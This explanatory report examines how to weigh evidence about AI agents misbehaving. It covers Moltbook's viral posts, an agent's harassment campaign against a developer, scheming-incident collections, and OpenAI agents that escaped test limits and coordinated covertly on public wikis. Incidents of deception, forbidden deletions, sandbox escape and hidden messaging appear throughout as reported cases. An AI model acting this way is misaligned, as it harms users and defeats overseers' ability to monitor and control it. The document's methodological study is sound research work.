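| No such attack had happened before | Some support for a human author | OpenClaw agents had been loose on the internet for only a few weeks |

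Shambaugh concludes that the operator probably wrote part of the persona file, the agent added to it, and the agent then attacked without a specific order. This fits the evidence better than either alternative, though the 75% estimate may be a little high because so much of the evidence comes from the operator. Shambaugh also argues that who started the attack hardly matters to the public, because easy, untraceable harassment is dangerous whether a person or a program starts it. That is right about harassment, but who started the attack matters a great deal when judging whether an agent formed a goal.

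Even on Shambaugh's account, the evidence of a lasting goal is thin. At the end of *Two Hours of War*, the agent planned to document future incidents and "build a case for AI contributor rights", which sounds like the start of a campaign. But it then apologised and went back to submitting code. It may never have had a goal that would outlast the quarrel, or it may have dropped one because of the operator's message. The GitHub record doesn't include the operator's messages, so it can't show which happened.

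The session transcript for the two hours before the attack would settle most of this, if the model providers' records confirmed that nobody had altered it. The second explanation would be very unlikely if the transcript contained no human message between the rejection and the attack. A message telling the agent to "hit back" would mean it was carrying out an order. Shambaugh had no logs of the agent's activity outside GitHub.

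## Trace a viral story to its source

Scott Shambaugh knew from the start which account had attacked him, but most viral stories reach readers as a screenshot from a platform with thousands of accounts. Tracing one means finding the original post to confirm that it exists, identifying the account, testing who controlled it, and seeing whether the theme persists when people stop working on it. Moltbook in January and February 2026 is a good case to practise on, because outsiders attempted each of these steps and several research groups saved the posts.

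### The post behind the screenshot

The most alarming Moltbook screenshots showed agents discussing how to communicate in private. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, looked into the three that had spread furthest. Stewart reported in a post on X, quoted by 9to5Mac, that two led back to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps and that the third showed a post that doesn't exist.

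A link to a marketer supplies a motive and makes it quite likely that someone instructed the agent, but it does not prove that a person typed the words. A missing post is also ambiguous because somebody may have deleted it, and Reason (2026) says only that the post may never have existed. Searching for the exact wording in copies of the site made at the time can settle this. One copy isn't enough, because even a collection described as complete can miss posts. Li's study of the site's viral themes describes a complete collection of 226,938 posts up to 10 February, while *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combined ten public collections and counted 356,389 token-trading posts on 9 February alone.

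Even if a post exists, an agent may not have written it. Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, shared a post that called for spaces where humans couldn't watch. According to Business Today (2026), *MIT Technology Review* later found that a person pretending to be a bot had written it.

Stewart picked those three screenshots because they were the most viral, so the result is strong evidence about the stories that spread furthest but very weak evidence about everything else on the site. Fortune quotes Stewart giving a milder view of the site as a whole, that its content was probably a mixture of human writing, AI writing and something in between.

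Sometimes a check confirms a story. In Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, Scott Alexander doubted an agent's anecdote about the previous year because the agent software had existed only since the end of December. Another agent pointed to a Reddit comment by the first agent's owner, and Alexander found the comment, which was eight months old. The event had therefore happened, but before this kind of agent existed, so the agent's account must have come from notes, its owner or some earlier system rather than its own experience.

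### Who could post as an agent

Once the post and the account are known, the next step is to find out who could use the account. On Moltbook, almost anybody could for the first few days. Researchers at the security company Wiz found a database key in the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the key gave access to every agent's login credentials and let anyone rewrite existing posts, which the researchers confirmed by changing a live one.

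404 Media reported that the same fault let anyone take control of an agent and post whatever they wanted. The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly had found the fault independently. According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*, 404 Media verified the exposed database and tested the takeover on O'Reilly's account with permission.

Wiz's timeline dates the fix for the flaw that let outsiders rewrite posts to 00:44 UTC on 1 February. Until then, a stranger could have posted under an agent's name or changed what a post said, including during the days when the religion and the anti-human manifestos first appeared. Forgery was easy, but this doesn't show that anyone forged a particular famous post. A person could also pose as an agent without using the leak, by sending an ordinary web request.

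The database also listed about 17,000 owners for 1.5 million registered agents, or 88 agents per owner. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", and Fortune (2026) repeated the quote. But the ratio is based on registrations, which anyone could inflate with a simple loop, and most registered agents never posted.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a later study of accounts that did post, found a very different ratio. It collected 1.3 million posts by 120,811 authors over 40 days and identified 106,916 X accounts linked to agents as owners, all but eight of which had exactly one agent. The paper's conclusion that there were no bot farms is too strong, because about 71% of the owner accounts had a default picture and no description, and one person can open many such accounts. The number of people behind the active agents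 is therefore unknown. There could be far more than one person for every 88 agents, but still well under one per agent.

Once the agent's owner is known, the next step is to find out what the owner told it to do. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that he searched X for the prompts people had given their agents and found four cases, most of them variants of "go viral" or "be crazy". Daily Dot describes a user who posted screenshots showing that they had directed their bot to announce a plan to "overthrow humanity". Alexander points out that people who publish their prompts may not be typical. But a manifesto is much less surprising if the agent was told to go viral, even if the owner never chose the subject.

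### Measuring the rhythm of posts

Most owners published neither prompts nor logs, so Li looked for signs of human control in the timing of public posts. An agent whose heartbeat wakes it every four hours should post at even intervals, and a person who prompts it on a whim should make those intervals uneven.

Li measures this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. If an account leaves gaps of 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours, the mean is 4.0 hours and the standard deviation about 0.08, so the coefficient is about 0.02. If the gaps are 0.2, 9, 0.5 and 14 hours, the mean is about 5.9 hours and the standard deviation about 6.8, so the coefficient is about 1.14. Dividing by the mean lets researchers compare accounts that post hourly with accounts that post daily.

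In Li's scheme, a coefficient below 0.5 indicates an autonomous agent, one above 1.0 indicates human influence, and anything between is ambiguous. Li used only posts, because agents may comment in reaction to others, and required at least five posts per account. Of 55,932 accounts, 9,838 met this requirement. Li classified 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as ambiguous. The other 46,094 accounts, or 82%, had too few posts, so the results do not describe the typical agent on the site.

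Five posts give only four gaps, so some of the labels can depend on which formula is used for the standard deviation. The 1.14 figure comes from the usual formula for a sample, which divides the sum of squared deviations by three. The other common formula divides by four and gives 0.99, which would move the account from human-influenced to ambiguous. Li's description of the method doesn't specify which formula the study used.

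### Regular humans and irregular agents

A larger problem is that a heartbeat wakes an agent without requiring it to post. According to Li, the agent browses at each check and then decides whether to write anything. If it posts with probability p at each check, independently of the others, the coefficient of variation is √(1 − p), so only an agent that posts at more than three-quarters of its checks would fall below 0.5. The table applies the method to hypothetical accounts whose operation is specified in the example.

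| How the account works | Coefficient | Li's label |
|---|---|---|
| Agent posts at every four-hour check | 0 | Autonomous |
| Agent posts at a random half of its checks | 0.71 | Ambiguous |
| Agent posts at a random tenth of its checks | 0.95 | Ambiguous |
| Agent posts at every check for five days at four-hour intervals, then five days at half-hour intervals | 1.24 | Human-influenced |
| Agent leaves 20 gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours, when the site was down | 1.48 | Human-influenced |
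| Agent posts every half-hour on a laptop that sleeps 16 hours a day | 2.58 | Human-influenced |
| A person's script publishes that person's own text every four hours | 0 | Autonomous |

Two of these rows describe site-wide events. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found that the check-in interval changed from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. That date falls within Li's two weeks, so an agent that obeyed the new file exactly would have become less regular. The site also went offline for a time. Li describes discarding gaps shorter than one second, but doesn't mention discarding the long gap that the shutdown left in the record of every account active before and after it.

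As Li acknowledges, no one has tested the method on a large set of accounts where it is known who was in control. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) ran its own agents on Moltbook with a 20-minute timer, for about 400 sessions per agent in a week. The researchers restarted failed sessions by hand, sometimes at a higher or lower frequency. This small example suggests a problem such a test would face, because a person disturbed the timing without choosing what the agents wrote.

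Zerhoudi and colleagues used the same statistic and drew the opposite conclusion. Among the 100 busiest accounts that were active near the end of the 40 days they studied, 99 were irregular. But these accounts typically acted within four minutes of their previous action, and the busiest had a median gap of 0.012 seconds over 58,995 posts and comments, which is faster than any person can type. The irregularity came from programs that work in bursts and then pause.

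Timing is therefore better evidence that a program was posting than that a person was. In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) uses a dataset with sub-second timestamps to present three agents whose machine signatures, in Lewis's view, rule out human puppeteering. These signatures are good evidence against a person typing each post, but they can't rule out a person having written the agent's interests into its persona file, because that would leave the same signature.

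Irregular timing is also too common to reveal much about any one account. It appeared in 54.8% of the classified accounts, so finding it in one of them can multiply the probability that a person was prompting that account by at most 1 / 0.548, or about 1.8. The increase is that large only if every prompted account has irregular timing. A reader who initially put the probability at 30% could raise it to 55% at most.

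If timing detected human influence, it should agree at least loosely with other signs of that influence. Li checked posts for promotional language, mentions of finished tasks and forced talk about being an AI. None of these markers had a significant association with timing, and neither did the features of the owners' X accounts. Li argues that the signals measure different aspects of influence, since an owner can schedule advertisements at regular intervals. That may be right, but one would see the same result if timing mostly reflected laptops being asleep and agents having nothing to post, so the result doesn't support the method.

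### Where six viral themes began

Li then applied the method to the stories that had made Moltbook famous. For each of six themes, Li searched for the earliest post or comment containing certain keywords, classified its author by timing, and compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | Timing of the first author | Fall in share after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
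| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Ambiguous (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Probably human-seeded |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classifiable | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret language | Not classifiable | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

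The finding that spread, that no viral theme began with a clearly autonomous agent, is less decisive when compared with the site as a whole. Only four of the six first authors could be classified, and only 15.3% of classified accounts were autonomous. If the four were a random draw from those accounts, there would be a 51% chance (0.847⁴) that none were autonomous and a 39% chance that at least three were irregular. The accounts that started the viral themes had much the same timing as other accounts on the site.

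The keywords are also too broad. The list for consciousness includes "existence" and "awareness", and the list for hostility includes "humans are", which would also match compliments. The earliest consciousness post that Li found was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. It may well be the first post on the site to use a listed word, but it is probably not the one that alarmed people.

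The search worked better for Crustafarianism. It led to an announcement on 29 January, at 20:40 UTC, that the Church of Molt was open and had 63 seats left for prophets. Li regards the absurd tone and the exact number as hallmarks of human writing, but a language model can easily produce both, and 63 is what remains of 64 seats after the founder takes one. The human help that Alexander suspected may have been only a standing prompt to keep working on the religion, a possibility Astral Codex Ten raises. The story can therefore be traced to a founding post, an account and its owner, who posts as rk. Tracing it further would require rk to publish the prompt and logs.

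The verdicts also changed between versions of the study. Complex quotes an earlier version in which three of the six themes traced to irregular accounts, one was mixed and two had too little history to classify. In the later version, four themes show signs of human origin. Hostility to humans was added because it fell steeply after the shutdown, so its classification depends heavily on how that fall is interpreted.

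### Whether the themes outlasted human effort

The shutdown looked like a natural experiment. When Moltbook came back on 3 February, it had reset every agent's login token, so each owner had to enter a new one. Li reasoned that themes dependent on human effort would fade, and that the order in which agents returned would show whether the timing labels were right.

The study gives two accounts of that order. In one, human-influenced agents returned first, based on the finding that 87.7% of the authors who posted in the first six hours were irregular, against 36.9% overall. In the other, heartbeat agents resumed "before human operators re-engaged", which is how Li explains an autonomous share of 47.9% between 3 and 6 February. The percentages could both be correct because they cover different periods, but the explanations contradict each other. The second also conflicts with the token reset,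 since a heartbeat could do nothing until a person had entered the new token. The 36.9% baseline is also inconsistent with the 54.8% that Li reports for irregular accounts in the full data.

An early return shows that an owner noticed quickly. Attentive owners may prompt their agents more often, but they may just check their computers often.

Even the length of the shutdown is uncertain. Li says it lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the methods section are almost 68 hours apart. The introduction gives the start date as 1 February, which would make it 44 hours. With either start date, there should have been no activity on the site on 2 February, but Li counts 101 comments that four accounts made that day, and Zerhoudi and colleagues describe a burst of activity around then. Li wrote the paper within three weeks with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

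The falling shares can't be tied to human effort without a comparison. All six themes declined, including "my human", which Li attributes to the site's own suggestions and not to owners. Small talk, such as greetings and personal updates, also declined, by 59.8%, or 2.5-fold. Consciousness and cryptocurrency fell by the same factor, and Crustafarianism by only slightly more. Unless people had also been prompting the greetings, these declines reflect a change in the whole site. The exception is hostility to humans, which fell almost three times as steeply as small talk, though from a very low level (0.43% of posts to 0.06%).

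A sounder check would be to follow the same accounts before and after the break, compare each theme with other topics in those accounts, and ask the owners what they changed when they logged back in.

### What made the stories visible

Where a post came from and why people saw it are separate questions, and people often mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other. A person wrote the post that Karpathy shared, and it became famous because of Karpathy's following, which would have spread it just as far if an agent had written it.

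Attention on Moltbook was very unequal. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 53.9% of posts had no upvotes, while the top 1% of agents received 43.5% of all upvotes. The Gini coefficient for upvotes across posts, which is 0 when every post has the same number and 1 when one post has them all, was about 0.78. Votes were almost uncorrelated with post length (0.06), and the account with the most karma, the site's reputation score, had written only four posts. A high rank on Moltbook was therefore poor evidence that agents had found a post interesting.

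Rankings also changed after the stories had spread. Shellraiser once ranked first with 316,416 upvotes, but no post in the 40-day data has more than 7,858, so the site had apparently removed or corrected the higher count. Anyone who traces such a story later needs a dated copy of the ranking to understand why the post became famous.

Posts that matched Moltbook's own suggestions tended to get more upvotes. In its instructions to agents, called the skill file, the platform suggested that they share something they had helped their human with, ask for advice on a tricky problem, or discuss life as an agent. Li found that 2.46% of posts matched these suggestions, and that they averaged 38.2 upvotes against 7.7 for the rest. A few very popular posts can produce such a gap between averages, and the typical advantage was much smaller than this 4.9-fold difference suggests. From the test statistic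 that Li reports, a randomly chosen matching post would have more upvotes than a randomly chosen non-matching one about 63% of the time, counting ties as half.

The file gave agents a subject to post about. It may also have made agents that had read it more likely to vote for posts on that subject, which would have made those posts more visible. A reader who saw only the top posts would have concluded that agents spontaneously love to talk about their humans.

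People had a financial reason to seek attention for a post, whoever wrote it. Daily Dot reported that at least 19% of Moltbook bots were launching crypto coins. Feng and colleagues found that machine-readable commands for a token-trading scheme called mbc-20 made up 57.2% of all posts in the first month and 96% of posts on 9 February. These commands rarely interested anyone. Coins named after well-known agents mattered more for the viral stories, because their holders gained from each new headline.

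Well-known people then spread the stories to an audience that had never seen the site. Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* quotes Elon Musk, who called it "the very early stages of the singularity", alongside Stewart's warning that much of it was fake. Reason cites a *New York Post* headline claiming that bots were plotting humanity's downfall. None of these remarks added evidence about who had written the posts. Karpathy and Musk had seen the same filtered selection as everyone else, so their agreement doesn't count as two independent judgements.

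The private-language story shows that a post's visibility and its production can have very different explanations. Marketers of messaging apps help to explain the story's visibility. Fortune (2026) offers the training data as an explanation for its production, since that data is full of science fiction about machines and of people asking to continue a chat in private. The data probably also includes press coverage of a 2017 Facebook experiment in which bots developed their own language. Batra, a researcher from that experiment, told the magazine that "we're hearing an echo of an echo of an echo". On this account, agents could write such posts without a marketer's involvement, even if marketing was the reason that anyone read them.

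Popular posts and stories can also influence what agents post next. An agent that browses the most popular posts has them in its context when it writes its own, and an owner who reads about a lobster church may tell an agent to join. Feng and colleagues report that agents posted more after their most upvoted post, especially agents with high karma. They measured the share of an agent's posts that came after that peak. That share would also be high if votes were easier to get in the site's early days, so it cannot establish that the votes caused the extra posts.

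### What was left

After going through the site at length, Alexander judged it "not too real yet", but he didn't think it was empty. He notes in Astral Codex Ten that Crustafarianism and Emergence had lasted three days and gathered dozens or hundreds of adherents. He was also willing to believe a much more mundane case. One agent offered a dollar in cryptocurrency to any other agent that reviewed its owner's product and posted about it, and at least one seems to have done so and collected the dollar. The task was short enough for an agent to finish without help, and the payment would leave a record that anyone can check.

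Later studies confirm that the religious talk was fairly widespread and went beyond a handful of screenshots. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) used a program to group posts from the first 12 days by similarity of meaning, and found more than 60 topics. They identify one of the 16 most prominent topics with Crustafarianism, and its typical words include "sacred", "church" and "covenant". In Li's keyword search, the theme appeared in about half a percent of posts before the shutdown, a much smaller share than a reader of the headlines would have guessed.

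There is much less evidence that agents built anything together. In the 40-day data, 91.4% of authors never returned to the discussion under their own posts, and in 85.6% of discussions no comment received a reply. A separate team, Li, Li and Zhou (2026), tested in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* whether agents changed through contact with one another. They found that agents barely adapted to feedback or to the accounts they dealt with, and that no lasting leaders emerged, although the site's average subject matter settled quickly.

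If agents hardly influence one another, the idea of an AI society with its own faith is harder to support. But similar posts from many accounts are then more likely to have a shared cause than to be copies, which makes them more useful for studying what single agents tend to do. Li and colleagues suggest the underlying model or the initial prompt as the cause, but they did not control what any owner wrote, so their data can't separate the two.

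The complaints about spam may be the best candidate for an unprompted response to events. When mbc-20 commands flooded the site, agents in 90 communities unrelated to trading wrote about it. Feng and colleagues collected 886 such posts and classed 305 as complaints. Alexander had asked whether posts on Moltbook had real causes. These complaints did, and the spam can be confirmed because the commands follow a fixed format that a program can count. Some owners may have been annoyed enough to prompt a complaint, but it is hard to see why hundreds would have.

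The complaints had no clear effect. On 14 February, Moltbook's operators added a rule against crypto promotion in the main forum, and Zerhoudi and colleagues report that crypto posts there then fell by 83%. By their figures, all other posts there fell by about 79% over the same period, so even the rule may have had very little effect.

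## Weigh reports collected from the open internet

Researchers who studied Moltbook could work from large saved copies of a single site. Most other reports of strange behaviour by agents are scattered across social media, blogs and company announcements, and several groups now gather them into collections. If people mostly report the striking cases, adding more reports doesn't correct for that, so a collection of hundreds can be weaker evidence than its size suggests. Researchers who study animals debated this problem decades before it came up with AI.

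### Seventy-five stories about primates

In the 1980s, primatologists told one another about monkeys and apes that seemed to deceive their companions, but each had seen only a few cases and hesitated to publish them. Whiten and Byrne (1988) pooled these stories in *Tactical deception in primates*. They looked for cases where an animal took an act from its normal behavior and used it, rarely and out of context, in a way likely to mislead a familiar individual to the actor's advantage. In one of their own examples, a baboon fleeing from another suddenly stood alert and stared at the horizon, as if it had seen a predator. The pursuer stopped to look and never resumed the chase.

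Whiten and Byrne sent a questionnaire to 115 primatologists, asking for records that matched their definition and examples. They included all 75 records they received, even doubtful ones in which the animal may have had no deceptive purpose or nobody was fooled. They added a few published cases but left out deception between species in captivity, which is harder to interpret. They did not claim that the sample was representative.

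Whiten and Byrne included every report they received, which kept them from picking favourites, but the primatologists had already chosen what to send and knew what kind of story the two wanted. Whiten and Byrne also noticed that most published cases involved chimpanzees, and wondered whether chimpanzee research attracts scientists who are keen to find cleverness.

A rate cannot be calculated from seventy-five stories without knowing how many hours of observation produced them. *Cognitive Evolution in Primates* describes a later catalogue whose compilers adjusted for how much people had studied each group. Baboons, and especially chimpanzees and bonobos, still had disproportionately many records, while lemurs and their relatives had none. The adjustment does not account for how readily researchers record ambiguous acts. If chimpanzee researchers were three times as likely as other researchers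 to record such an act, chimpanzees would still appear three times as deceptive after the adjustment.

Thomas, in *Misdescription and misuse of anecdotes and mental state concepts*, replied that anecdotes are not acceptable data in behavioural science. One inherent flaw is that nobody can be sure the observer saw enough of what mattered. A baboon, for instance, may have seen something in the distance that the observer missed. Collecting more anecdotes doesn't remove this flaw if other observers miss the same kind of thing.

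Whiten and Byrne had presented the collection as a first step that would expose ambiguities and lead to better databases. On that view, anecdotes supply hypotheses and show observers what to record next time, though some are much more useful than others. In one of the more useful ones, the primatologist Hans Kummer described a female baboon that took 20 minutes to shift about two metres behind a rock, where she groomed a young male. The group's leader often did not tolerate such grooming. From a cliff above, Kummer could judge that the leader saw her back but not her arms or face, which rules out the simpler explanation that she just moved until she could no longer see him. Kummer started watching because of the slow shuffle, before he knew how it would end, so the record doesn't depend on someone noticing the ending first.

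### From ape language to AI scheming

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, draw on a related dispute about whether apes can learn language. In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a young chimpanzee, Washoe, who learned to use 132 signs. On first seeing a swan, Washoe signed "water bird", which became a famous example of an ape combining words. But Washoe may have been naming the water and the bird separately. To tell which, the Gardners would have needed to know how often Washoe produced pairs of signs that made no sense.

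The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped to show that apes could use language, and he documented every interaction between a chimpanzee called Nim and the trainers. The videos showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim also repeated signs until a treat arrived, once making 16 signs in a row to ask for an orange. Nim's behaviour had looked like language in excerpts, but the full record was evidence against that interpretation.

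Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see the same weaknesses in research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend. They object that this research relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, has unclear theories, and uses language that assumes a model has beliefs and desires. One of their examples is a widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. Retellings often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders cannot check for other hints.

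They accept that OpenAI's o3 often cheated in one study, where it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a strong program. But they object that the study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, which may simply have been bad ones.

They also answer the objection that anecdotes are enough when the worry is the worst case. They give the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. A single bad call could be an honest mistake, and only a pattern would show cheating. This is right about tendencies, although one authentic log can still prove that a behaviour is possible. Another objection is that scheming would be so dangerous that any evidence should count. They reply that the stakes should not change how anyone assesses the evidence. A government could still decide to act on weak evidence because the stakes are high, as long as it doesn't call the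 evidence strong.

They concede that AI changes much faster than chimpanzees do, and that waiting for every control condition could make a study obsolete. But AI agents are also easier to retest. A researcher with the setup can restart an agent a hundred times, whereas nobody could raise Nim again from birth with different trainers, so AI researchers have less excuse for leaving an anecdote untested.

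Their own critique also relies on selected examples. They say the faults don't apply to every paper, but they don't count how many papers have each one.

### What 698 incidents consist of

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience, tries to replace scattered anecdotes about scheming with systematic counts. The team searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or a strong reaction, and included an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation.

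| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap language model flagged as possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at 5 or more out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

The first model had instructions to keep borderline posts, and the second to be conservative. A score of 5 requires clear evidence of behaviour that looks misaligned or covert, and ordinary explanations must be less plausible, but the evidence may be partial or there may be doubts about credibility. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5 and only 30 scored 7 or more, so the total depends heavily on where the threshold is set. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention.

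Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested the scoring on 52 posts. Opus agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other (0.77 versus 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is reassuring about typical posts, but the test was too small to reveal much about rare errors. If Opus wrongly passed one in 400 of the 183,420 posts, about 459 of the 895 would be false, yet a test of 52 posts would have at least an 88% chance of containing no such error.

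Merging duplicates was essential, since 112 of the 895 posts were about one OpenClaw agent that deleted a user's emails. But some duplicates remained. After a manual check, the researchers still counted five posts about the coding service Replit as five incidents, although they described two as about a deleted database, two as about a wiped codebase, and one as a round-up of several agents' misdeeds.

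MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh was the only incident to score 8, the highest score in the collection. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the agent acted outside its deployer's intentions, a more confident claim than Shambaugh's own estimate.

Some other reports rely on an agent's confession. One agent recommended a design that kept it in a central role, then said it had a "control bias" when its user confronted it. An accused model may confess to whatever motive the user suggests, much as the chimpanzee Nim made the signs his trainers prompted.

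The collection also provides little evidence about spontaneous projects, because the scoring instructions exclude jokes, promotional posts and extended role-play about sentience or breaking free. A report of an agent founding a church would probably have scored close to zero. Most of the published examples involve agents that disobeyed, lied or took forbidden shortcuts during assigned work.

The researchers come closest to describing goal formation when they discuss coding assistants, some of which put code into live systems after users had forbidden it. They suspect that such assistants may have acquired an implicit goal to code. A simpler explanation is that the assistants were trying to finish the user's task and ignored a restriction. To distinguish between these explanations, one could give an assistant a task that needs no code and see whether it writes some anyway.

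### Why the monthly count rose

The number of incidents rose by a factor of 4.9, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose by a factor of 1.3. The rise in incidents is far too large to be random variation in daily counts, and general talk about AI can't explain it.

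Neither comparison measures how many people were using agents. Several agent products, including OpenClaw, appeared during those five months, and people who joke about AI on X don't necessarily use agents. An incident enters the count only if an agent misbehaves, a user notices, the user posts an image or link, and the search finds it. If agent use tripled and users became 1.6 times as likely to post what they saw, the count would rise 4.8-fold even if agents behaved the same way as before.

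A widely shared story can also prompt people to report other incidents. Merging the 112 posts about deleted emails keeps that story from being counted 112 times, but users who read it may have decided to share their own mishaps, and each of those would count as a new incident.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge these explanations and say that their method can't reliably track changes in a model's tendencies. They also expect the true number of incidents to be higher, because many users never report what they see and companies may forbid employees to share transcripts. When so many incidents go unreported, the count can grow simply because people start reporting a larger share of them. Common Dreams nevertheless introduced the study by writing that chatbots "are increasingly going rogue".

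To find out whether behaviour had changed, researchers would need the number of agent sessions in each month, or a fixed group of users who shared every log, including uneventful ones. AI companies have the session counts.

### Messages on a dormant wiki

Posts on X can't reveal behaviour that no user sees. On 4 September 2026, four researchers known as the Nightingale collective reported that AI agents had been using DSEWiki, a German wiki for programmers, to exchange messages. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. It then received roughly 17,000 posts in a few months.

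*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarises how four researchers found them. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, the researchers began looking for other traces of agents on the internet. They asked a language model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website an agent with restricted web access might still be able to edit. Its answers included early wikis, and a follow-up question produced the name of a specific wiki program. SiliconANGLE adds that the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

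The agents started posting on DSEWiki on 24 May and made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. A moderator had noticed the pages by 2 June, but they looked like spam. So more than three months passed between the first posts and a public report, although anyone could have read the pages. The lack of reports that summer was no evidence that agents weren't posting there.

Before OpenAI commented, the evidence that its agents were responsible was circumstantial. About half the accounts had names that referred to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but an impostor could have chosen those names. *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* (Lacsina) reports that much of the activity came from Microsoft's cloud service, which rents servers to many customers. The timing was better evidence. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the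 activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site.

OpenAI confirmed the main point the day after the report. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company acknowledged a "wiki incident" in which its agents "wrote to several internet sites". It did not name the sites, or say how many agents took part or when it had found out.

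The number of agents is still hard to establish. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* counts 3,700 distinct self-chosen names, but one agent can use several names and several agents can share one. There may also have been fewer independent discoveries than agents. Willison suggests that training may have taught later agents where to look, in which case thousands of them could have relied on a single discovery.

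The agents were also working on assigned tests, with research questions to answer within a time limit, and they left one another answers. Nobody had told them to set up a message board, so it fits the definition of a spontaneous project, but the tests explain why they did. The episode is therefore much better evidence that agents find unexpected ways to pursue assigned goals than that they form their own goals. It would be stronger evidence that they form their own goals if they had maintained the board after it stopped helping with any test.

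### How known names shape the next search

Within hours of the report, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave its data to an AI agent and told it to search the web for the same odd names and repeated phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes the volunteer group that formed around such searches. The group soon traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most finds were a handful of posts, many lacked independent confirmation, and the volunteers couldn't link most of the sites to any company.

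A later article, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026), reports nearly 30 edits on the chemistry wiki between May and July. It also reports that agents exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites, some about a task involving cancer statistics in Iowa. Some of the newly found activity took place before or after the period covered by the original report, so the first search had missed part of the activity.

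Searching for known names is a sensible way to follow a lead, but it mostly finds agents like the first ones. It would miss agents that used other names or wrote in private channels, and another company's agents if they wrote differently. If most of the agents found seem to come from OpenAI, one reason will be that the search terms came from agents that called themselves OpenAI researchers.

The same problem affects any estimate of how many sites remain unfound. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two independent samples. If one search found 12 sites, another found 10, and 8 appeared in both, this method would estimate a total of 12 × 10 / 8, or 15. But if both searches looked for the same names, sites without those names would appear in neither, and the estimate would leave them out.

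Collections based on news reports can list the same incident several times and date it wrongly. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an incident monitor that had at least three entries for the wiki case by 6 September, all with AI-generated summaries. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the events to spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) has them starting in May 2023. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines them with the attack on Hugging Face. Anyone who plotted incidents by the dates in the first two summaries would show one in 2023 and another in 2024, although the wiki case happened in neither year.

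### What companies disclose about their own agents

AI companies can see what volunteers can't, including full transcripts and the number of runs. But they also have reasons to keep embarrassing cases quiet, such as an agent's misuse of somebody else's website, while people who post on social media have reasons to share the strangest cases, such as an agent's religion. These two biases don't cancel out, because they affect different behaviours.

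OpenAI's disclosures in the summer of 2026 varied in what they covered.

| Disclosure | What it included | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| First announcement of the Hugging Face breach, July | The breach itself, which OpenAI says it made public the day after it began working with Hugging Face | Other services that the agents had reached |
| Outside investigation of the breach, August | More than 70,000 messages and about 1,300 transcripts | Most events outside roughly one week, and a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems |
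| Statement on the wiki, 5 September | Confirmation that OpenAI's agents wrote to several sites | The names of the sites, the number of agents, and the date OpenAI found out |
| Reporting framework, 16 September | Six reports on behaviour from the previous six months | Cases that OpenAI decides do not qualify |

By the end of July, OpenAI had corrected the first omission, announcing that the agents had reached more outside services than it initially reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026).

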